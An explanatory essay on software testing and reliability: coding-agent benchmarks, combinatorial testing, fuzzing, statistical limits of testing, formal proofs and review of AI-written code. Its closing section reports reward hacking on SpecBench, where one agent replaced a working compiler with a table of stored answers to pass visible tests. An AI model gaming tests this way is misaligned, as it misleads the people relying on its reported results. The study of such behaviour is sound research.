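The repair model also allows bug density to fall. Suppose a team's new features add 50 bugs a year, and the team makes 100 repairs, each with a 0.2 chance (p) of adding a new bug. The repairs remove 80 bugs on balance, so the team ends the year with 30 fewer. The total rises only if new features add bugs faster than the team can remove them. AI tools make this more likely, because they can increase the amount of new code much faster than the amount of careful checking.

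### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files at once and run the program. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects whose developers began using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it. The study measures how each adopting project changed, then subtracts the change expected based on the comparison projects.

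In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as much code as expected, but the advantage disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% on average and stayed high. A measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%.

Diminishing returns from accumulated problems can explain only part of this slowdown. The researchers found that projects slowed down when warnings or complexity increased, but they estimate that complexity would have to triple, or warnings increase about fivefold, to cancel Cursor's initial benefit. They think many developers probably became frustrated and stopped using the tool, which volunteers on open-source projects can easily do.

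Most of the extra warnings came from the extra code. After adjusting for program size, the researchers found that adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which suggests that AI-assisted code was about as likely to trigger one as other code. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The models available to those developers were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of these effects may have changed.

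### Agents that extend their own code

Several benchmarks now test what happens when an AI agent builds on its own earlier work. In SlopCodeBench, the agent writes a program from scratch and then receives a series of new requirements. For example, it might write a tool that searches Python files, then extend it to other languages, and later add search by code structure. The benchmark has 36 such problems, with 196 stages in total. After each stage, hidden tests cover both the new requirements and the earlier ones.

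None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. It passed the tests for the new requirement at 28.1% of stages, but at about half of those an earlier requirement was still unmet. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs, and the agents' code had an average erosion score of 0.68, twice that of the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end, although later requirements may simply have been harder.

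*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 98 substantial pieces of work taken from the histories of seven open-source projects. Leading models score above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best result was 38% when agents had to build on their own earlier code. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but regressions accumulated faster than they could repair them.

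Agents can score lower on a sequence of tasks than on a single task even if the code is not getting harder to work with, because every task in the sequence has to go right. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to build 73 software features in stages, with no feedback between stages. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the finished feature worked only 28.5% of the time. For the strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. A feature had 3.6 stages on average. If every stage were as hard as the first and independent of the others, the agents would complete an average feature about 19% of the time, and the strongest agent would do so about 52% of the time. The actual results are not clearly worse than these estimates. Much of the fall therefore comes from having to get several stages right.

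Wang and colleagues found a strong link between consecutive stages. Agents delivered the new behaviour 70.2% of the time after a successful stage but only 22.6% of the time after a failed one. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Difficulty must explain some of this link, since an agent that fails one stage of a hard feature will probably fail the next too.

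Agents rarely damaged what already worked. Of the features whose new behaviour was correct, only 3.3% had broken earlier behaviour. Deng and colleagues did find regressions, but their tests were different. Their projects averaged 14 pieces of work instead of 3.6 stages, which gave damage more time to build up, and their best score came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the difficulty of a task from the quality of the code the agent starts with. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent had to make the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from its own. The task and the tests were the same both times, so any consistent difference must come from the starting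 code.

Across 1,996 such pairs, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. The researchers then divided the pairs according to whether the agent's earlier code had passed its own tests:

| Agent's earlier code | Number of pairs | All tests pass, starting from developers' code | All tests pass, starting from agent's code |
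|---|---|---|---|
| Already failing a test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passing every test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The disadvantage came almost entirely from bugs the agent had left behind. Where its earlier code worked, the agent did slightly better than it did with the developers' code, though the difference could be due to chance. The result in the first row is partly true by definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test must repair it to count as successful. But these agents were also 7.6 percentage points less likely to complete the new task itself. In one case, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting a file into lines and then repeated the fault in the next task.

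This is evidence against the idea that AI-written code becomes harder to extend merely because it is badly organised. SlopCodeBench provides similar evidence. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of bad code, its code became tidier, with average erosion falling from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Disorder may still matter over longer periods. Pan and colleagues followed each program through only three changes, half of the programs had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and a typical change affected 17 lines, so an entangled structure like that of OS/360 would have had little chance to develop. The comparison in the second row also covers only cases where the agent had already succeeded, which were easier than the rest.

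Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests still pass before they finish a change. This depends on having the right tests. The agents in this experiment could not see the tests they were failing, and an agent that writes its own tests may make the same mistake in both the code and the test.

These benchmarks keep the agent fixed while the program changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that evidence that a program has changed does not establish that the agent working on it has changed. A better agent might later repair the bugs that an earlier one left behind.

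A rough comparison of successive models on SlopCodeBench suggests that over about the same period, OpenAI's models got better at extending their own code while Anthropic's did not. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, the share of stages where every test passed rose from 9.7% to 14.8%, and erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the share fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.2%, and erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

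## How testing effort grows with complexity

A test suite catches a regression only if one of its tests triggers the fault. The number of situations that can arise in a program grows much faster than its number of features, so developers test a small sample of these situations. The testing effort depends on how small that sample can safely be.

### Why nobody tests everything

A program with 20 on/off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, because each setting doubles the number. At one test a second, a computer would need 12 days to try them all. With ten more settings, it would need 34 years. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. The inputs have 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 3,200 years to try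 them all.

Paths through the code multiply in the same way. A program that makes 20 independent yes/no decisions in sequence has 1,048,576 possible paths. A loop that makes one such decision and repeats 20 times has just as many, although a programmer can write it in a few lines.

A program can pass a long run of tests and still fail on the next input. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Stephen Wolfram searched through very simple theoretical computers, called Turing machines, for ones that add 1 to any number. One machine gives the right answer for every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. Such failures were most likely at numbers like 15 and 63, whose binary digits are all 1s. A tester who understood how the machines worked would therefore try those numbers first and need far fewer tests than someone working through the numbers in order.

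### What code coverage misses

*Code coverage* is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Line coverage counts lines. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so an "if" is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition both true and false.

Tests with full line and branch coverage can still miss bugs. Suppose a shop's program takes 40% off the price for staff and 70% off for clearance goods. In one test, a staff member buys a full-price item, and in another, an ordinary customer buys a clearance item. Together the two tests run every line and take every branch, but they cover only two of the four paths through the program. On one of the untested paths, a staff member buys a clearance item, and the program adds the discounts and takes 110% off, so the shop owes the buyer money.

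SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* describes how tests can reach 100% branch coverage without trying every condition in a decision. SQLite is a small database program that runs inside phones and web browsers, and some of its code checks whether either of two flags is on. One test with the first flag on and another with both off produce both outcomes, which counts as 100% branch coverage even though no test has turned on the second flag. The developers add markers to the code to check that the tests have tried each flag.

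### Testing pairs of settings

The shop's bug needs only two conditions to be true together. If most bugs are like this, testers can find them without trying every combination.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA system that stores scientific data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that a single setting or input value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. The 2004 paper also reviewed earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the faults behind 109 recalls of medical devices. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six.

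Covering all pairs takes surprisingly few tests. A phone app with three on/off settings has eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Dark mode | Large text | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

These tests cover all four on/off combinations of any two settings, so they would trigger any bug that depends on two settings. They would miss a bug that appears only when all three settings are on.

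The saving increases with the number of settings because one test covers many pairs at once. Twenty on/off settings form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, or 760 in total. A test with randomly chosen settings has a one in four chance of covering any particular combination, so each test leaves about three-quarters of the remaining ones uncovered. After 24 random tests, fewer than one is left on average. A hundred settings have 19,800 combinations, 26 times as many, but reaching the same point takes only 35 random tests. Carefully chosen tests reduce these numbers to 8 and 10.

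In general, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t settings grows in proportion to

vᵗ log n

where n is the number of settings and v is the number of values each can take. Adding settings is cheap, because the logarithm grows slowly. Covering larger combinations is expensive. For the device with 20 inputs of ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of four inputs would take about 20,000 tests. Covering every combination of six would take at least a million. This is still a tiny fraction of 10²⁰.

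These results weaken the engineering argument's second premise, that testing effort grows with program complexity. Although the number of possible situations grows exponentially, the number of tests needed to trigger most known bugs grows slowly. Finding the remaining bugs takes much more effort. The 2010 guide warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and advises against relying on it for critical software.

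The failure records may also make bugs look simpler than they are. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions involved, and failures with many conditions are harder to reproduce and explain. The method works less well for bugs that depend on the order of events, and testers have to divide continuous quantities such as temperature into a few ranges. NIST, the American standards institute, developed much of this work. Its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says the method does not guarantee finding every defect, but reports that in several studies, tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

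Testers also need to know the correct output for each test. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, a thousand generated inputs are of little use if nobody can work out what the program should do with them. The easiest solution is to look only for crashes, which are wrong whatever the input.

### Why fuzzing finds fewer and fewer new bugs

Fuzzing is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs, usually to find crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied what a team gains from fuzzing on more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

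More machines find known bugs proportionally faster. In one set of 25 programs, a single machine took an average of 5 hours 40 minutes to find a given number of vulnerabilities, which 512 machines would find in less than a minute. But finding more vulnerabilities within the same time limit required exponentially more machines, so each additional vulnerability might take twice as many machines as the one before.

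Each further bug takes more testing to find because some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers the first bug, one in 2,000 the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. If a random input has probability p of triggering a bug, then n inputs will find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 63% when n = 1/p. A thousand inputs have about a 63% chance of finding the first bug. The number of inputs must double to give each further bug the same chance, so the tenth needs 512,000 inputs. A team that doubles its machines can run those inputs in half the time, or it can run twice as many in the same time and expect to find only about one more bug.

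Böhme and Falk's exponential law depends on a few bugs being easy to trigger and a great many being extremely hard. Their measurements fit such a distribution well. If all the bugs were equally rare, testing effort would not rise exponentially. For example, if each input had a one in 1,000 chance of triggering any given bug, 5,000 inputs would find more than 99% of them.

The study simulated hundreds of machines by dividing the times recorded on one machine by the number of machines. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, so real runs would need more computing. The law applies only to running more copies of the same fuzzer. One practitioner who commented on the findings said that better ways of generating inputs, such as using the grammar of the files a program reads, can reduce the computing needed by orders of magnitude. Like the new algorithms that produced sudden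 gains in program speed, a better fuzzer gives a team a large improvement, after which returns diminish again.

The exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find more bugs can also protect users. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, increases the number to 2.5 million, and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most another five.

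### How much test code SQLite has

SQLite has hundreds of times as much test code as product code. The table leaves out blank lines and comments.

| Version | Lines of product code | Lines of test code | Test lines per product line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite 3.7.0 (2010) | 70,600 | 45.7 million | 647 |
| SQLite 3.16.2 (2017) | 122,900 | 91.6 million | 745 |
| SQLite 3.42.0 (2023) | 155,800 | 92.1 million | 590 |

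From 2010 to 2017, the product grew by 74% while the test code doubled, so each new line of product code came with about 877 lines of tests. The engineering argument predicts this pattern. But over the next six years the product grew by 27% and the test code by only 0.5%, or about 14 lines of tests for each new line. The existing tests may already have covered much of what the new code could break. The developers also added a fourth independent testing system during this period, and some kinds of testing, such as fuzzing, need little written test code.

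Lines of test code are a poor measure of human effort. An earlier version of SQLite had 5,830,161 test cases in a single collection of scripts, far more than anyone could write by hand.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, and a computer checks each step. Wolfram, for example, gives a short proof that one of his Turing machines adds 1 to every number, which no amount of testing could establish.

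The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the formal proof of its correctness in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and took 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code. It took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools and methods, which is roughly nine times as much work as the kernel took. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years because it could reuse those tools and methods.

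The proof establishes that the C code meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of bug, such as writing outside an allotted area of memory. The original proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and it did not cover the start-up code or about 600 lines of hand-written machine-level code. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program. No proof can show that the specification describes what people want. If the shop's specification required adding the two discounts together, a proof would confirm that the program did so, even though staff would then get more than 100% off clearance goods.

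AI could make proofs much easier to produce because a computer can check them. If a language model writes a faulty proof, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, without a person having to read either attempt. Wolfram reports that a language model with access to a proof checker eventually proved that one of his small machines was correct.

Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues ran a larger test in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), asking language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps, but on only 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. On an older set of Dafny tasks that asked only for the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

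These tasks are much smaller than seL4, so success on them does not show how much effort per line a large system would need, where thousands of proofs have to fit together. But the figure of 20 person-years measures human labour in the 2000s and is no longer a safe guide to the effort a proof requires. If that effort continues to fall, writing specifications and deciding whether they are right will make up more of the remaining work.

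### Human review and AI-written code

Most teams rely on tests and on colleagues who read each change before it becomes part of the product. AI tools have made writing changes much faster, but people don't read them any faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Slow review could explain part of this gap, but so could testing, planning or code that was never worth releasing.

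*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at one software company, using data on 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers:

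| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so people still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

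When developers started using AI, their output rose by 44% in repositories (separately stored collections of code) created since 2022. In older repositories it rose by only 12%, an increase that could be due to chance. This fits the view that older, more entangled programs are harder to improve, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

The returns to spending fell steeply. From July 2025 to April 2026, spending per developer on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool by then, rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of this spending replaced spending on an earlier tool, which the researchers could not include, so the true fall was probably smaller.

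Less human review did not visibly raise the proportion of faulty changes. Developers submitted more pull requests that reversed an earlier change, but their share of all pull requests stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures can miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes.

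Human review therefore limits progress only as long as a company requires it. This company allowed more changes through without it, and the share that developers reversed did not rise in the short term. Either the automated reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, or the human reviews had not been catching many serious bugs, or the damage takes longer to appear. In the last case, the company has only postponed the checking.

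## How many trials rare failures and small gains require

Finding a rare bug takes many tests. Showing that no serious bug remains can take even more, because a team that sees no failures may have been lucky. Small improvements are also hard to confirm, because a slightly better system can score lower than its predecessor by chance.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a proportion p of its inputs, and a tester tries n inputs chosen independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have produced one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

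(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million clean trials. If one of the trials fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million.

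Each tenfold cut in the failure rate therefore takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the program stays the same. If a developer changes the program after two million clean trials, those trials apply to the old version, so strictly speaking the tester has to start again.

### Faults that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products. He estimated how long a single user would run a product, on average, before each fault caused a failure. Cobb and Mills (1990) reproduce his figures in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*. The figures were almost the same for all nine products, and the table gives the averages.

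| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of the failures a user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

If a product has 1,000 faults in these proportions, a user who runs it continuously would see about 8.4 failures a year. Repairing the four faults that cause the most failures would prevent 2.5 of those failures a year, while repairing the 334 rarest faults would prevent one failure every 15 years.

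Repairing a very rare fault can make the product less reliable, because the repair may create a new fault. The average fault in this product causes a failure about once in 120 years, because a few frequent faults raise the average failure rate. If a repair has a 15% chance of creating a fault of average frequency, repairing one of the rarest faults adds about six times as many failures as it prevents. The repair prevents more failures than it adds only if that chance is below about 2.4%, and the repair studies described earlier found much higher rates. Adams concluded that once a product had been in service for some time, a typical user would do better to wait for most faults to cause trouble than to install every repair in advance.

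If 50,000 customers run a product, a fault that each of them would meet once in 5,000 years causes about ten failures a year among them, so the vendor has to view it differently from any single customer.

Cobb and Mills used Adams's figures to argue that testers should choose inputs at random in proportion to how often people use them, because such tests tend to find the frequent faults first. They calculated that such testing raises the average time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover all the code, assuming that coverage tests find rare and frequent faults equally easily. The method suits a word processor better than a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which has to work in situations that almost never arise.

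### Diminishing returns in debugging

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) tracks the reliability of a military-style command and control system as its developers tested and repaired it. After 40 failures, the program had been tested for 6,380 units of running time and could be expected to run for another 289 units before failing again. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 74,364 units, and the expected time to the next failure was 1,054 units. Nearly 12 times as much testing had increased the expected time to failure less than fourfold.

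Reliability in this example grew roughly as the square root of testing time, a power law like the one in the first section, so doubling it took nearly four times as much testing. Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work, and their explanation fits Adams's table. As in fuzzing, testing tends to find the frequent faults first and take longer to find the rest, and each later repair also improves reliability less.

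### What testing can't establish

Some systems need to be so reliable that testing alone can't show whether they meet the requirement. Regulators of civil aircraft commonly ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

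They then asked whether the trend during debugging could shorten the tests. In an earlier experiment, the chance that one program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would reach the required level after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The trend also may not continue. According to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), such models are of limited use at best for predicting how reliable software under development will become, mainly because reliability often doesn't rise steadily as developers fix bugs.

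Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. In experiments, this has helped, but much less than it would if the versions' errors were unrelated. If each version were wrong on one input in a million and the errors were unrelated, two would be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one team's version gets wrong is more likely to cause an error in another team's version.

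A long record of success doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To justify much more confidence, the observer needs other evidence, such as experience with very similar programs, but software engineers have no agreed measure of similarity.

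These results limit how much reliability people can demonstrate before a system goes into use, but the system may be more reliable than that. For example, some telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of at most three minutes' downtime a year, which their operators learned by running many of them.

The limits also vary between systems. The aircraft computer in Butler and Finelli's example handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 on each flight. If a system handled one input an hour and each test still took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from more than a million years to about 32 years. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not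 in every case.

Cheaper computing has also helped. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stressed that their earlier paper was never meant to set a fixed numerical limit, and engineers can now simulate very large numbers of tests. But if a billion simulated tests show no failures, a mistake in the simulator, or in the program that checks the answers, becomes an uncomfortably likely explanation. More tests with the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

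### The cost of each further "nine"

Engineers who run online services describe reliability by the number of nines in the percentage of time a service works. A service with three nines works 99.9% of the time and is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Four nines allow 53 minutes and five nines about 5 minutes. Each additional nine removes 90% of the remaining downtime.

Google's engineers wrote in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that one further improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. This is a rule of thumb from people who run very large services, and they published no measurements to support it. It is plausible because higher reliability requires different remedies. A team may reach three nines (99.9% availability) by fixing bugs and restarting failed machines. Five nines (99.999%) allows about five minutes of downtime a year, which is too short for an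 engineer to wake up and find the fault, so the team has to build and test spare systems that take over automatically.

The book also explains why a company may choose to stop at 99.9% availability even if it knows how to reach 99.99%. If a service earns $1 million a year, the improvement keeps it running for an extra 0.09% of the time, which is worth about $900.

### Driving

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

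Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars caused no more injuries than human drivers.

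Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 96 million miles by June 2025. Over that distance, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, and 80% fewer with any injury. These are large differences in fairly common events, so tens of millions of miles are enough to detect them. For deaths, however, 96 million miles is only about a third of Kalra and Paddock's minimum.

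The 12.5-year estimate assumed a small test fleet. A taxi company that drives two million miles a week would cover 275 million miles in about two and a half years. Its passengers would pay for the testing, but they would also bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. The company would probably update its software many times in that time, so its record would cover many versions, and someone would have to argue that the latest is at least as safe as the earlier ones.

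### Measuring a small gain

Confirming an improvement requires comparing two success rates, and each contains some luck. Suppose two systems both succeed about a proportion p of the time, and a tester gives each one n separate tasks. The difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Researchers commonly want a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For this, the true difference δ must be about 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for n gives

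n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

The table applies this to systems that succeed about half the time.

| Gain in success rate | Tasks needed for each system |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 400 |
| 2 points | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| Half a point | 160,000 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed to confirm it. If a system's improvements get smaller, the amount of testing required therefore grows much faster than the improvements shrink.

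The number of tasks needed to demonstrate an improvement can rise even when each improvement removes the same proportion of errors. Showing that a system has halved its error rate from 10% to 5% takes about 440 tasks. Showing a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,800, and from 0.1% to 0.05% about 48,000. The number rises because failures become rarer, and the tester has to see enough of them to detect the difference.

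Testers can reduce these numbers by giving both systems the same tasks. When the systems get different tasks, most of the luck comes from one getting easier tasks than the other. With shared tasks, only those where one system succeeds and the other fails matter to the comparison. If these make up a share d of the total, the number of tasks needed is about 8d/δ². For example, if a new version's results differ from the old one's on 6% of tasks and it is two points better overall, the tester needs about 1,200 tasks instead of 10,000. The reduction is large when a developer has changed a system only slightly, because the two versions agree on most tasks. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on half the tasks, and the number needed would be 10,000 again.

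Even so, a benchmark of 500 shared tasks in this example can reliably detect only gains of about three points or more. Some real improvements will be too small to confirm. Developers can also mistake luck for progress if they test many changes and keep the one with the best score. This is a particular problem when AI systems select changes to their own code.

Another way to reduce testing is to combine changes. If ten changes each add half a point, and their effects add up, the combined version is five points better. With the first method, the tester needs only 1,600 tasks per system to detect that, compared with 160,000 for each change on its own. But this test can't show which changes helped, and a few may have done harm.

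These numbers matter more when each trial is expensive. A company can ask a language model 160,000 short questions, but it can't train 160,000 large models to compare two training methods. Researchers who develop such methods often have to test them on small models and assume that the gains carry over to large ones.

### Faulty tests

More trials reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct a faulty test. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and 50 of them have tests that reject correct solutions. A perfect system would score 90%. A system that scores 88% is failing only 10 of the 450 sound tasks, so it would have to solve all 10 to reach 90%. Someone who didn't know about the faulty tests would see a small gain followed by a plateau, and might conclude that the technology had reached its limit. A score of 94% would be more worrying than one of 90%, because the system would have passed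 at least 20 tests that reject correct solutions.

Benchmarks can contain many errors. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. Scores from before and after such a correction aren't directly comparable, so part of an apparent trend may come from the change in the problems.

A test suite can also omit something important even when its individual tests are sound. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, checking its work against a collection of more than 900 C programs. The compiler handled all of them correctly, but when Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave it 299 other tests, it passed 83.3%. It did well on valid programs but accepted many invalid ones, such as one that gives three numbers to a function designed for two. The original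 collection tested only whether valid programs worked, so it could not have revealed this problem.

### When the score separates from the goal

Choosing programs by test score can make a weak test suite more misleading. If a coding agent writes many versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most tests, that version may exploit a gap in the tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

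SpecBench, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, estimates the size of this effect. The tasks range from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets of tests. SpecBench measures the gap between the two pass rates.

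Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the average gap between the two scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated the gap. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap exceeded in the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some large programs were easy to divide into separate parts. The researchers explain the pattern by noting that combinations of features multiply faster than tests of single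 features, as in the earlier examples of interacting settings.

In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler. It first wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected this version over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

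Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although it looks like an ordinary bug that the visible tests missed. The gap they report between visible and held-out scores is best read as showing how much visible scores overstate quality, whatever the cause.

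More searching didn't reliably help. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents had 100 steps to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips. The visible score measured the speed of each piece on its own, but the real goal was to train a whole model faster. The gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Amdahl's law may explain part of this, because speeding up a small part of training saves little time overall. Some changes also slowed training or broke it.

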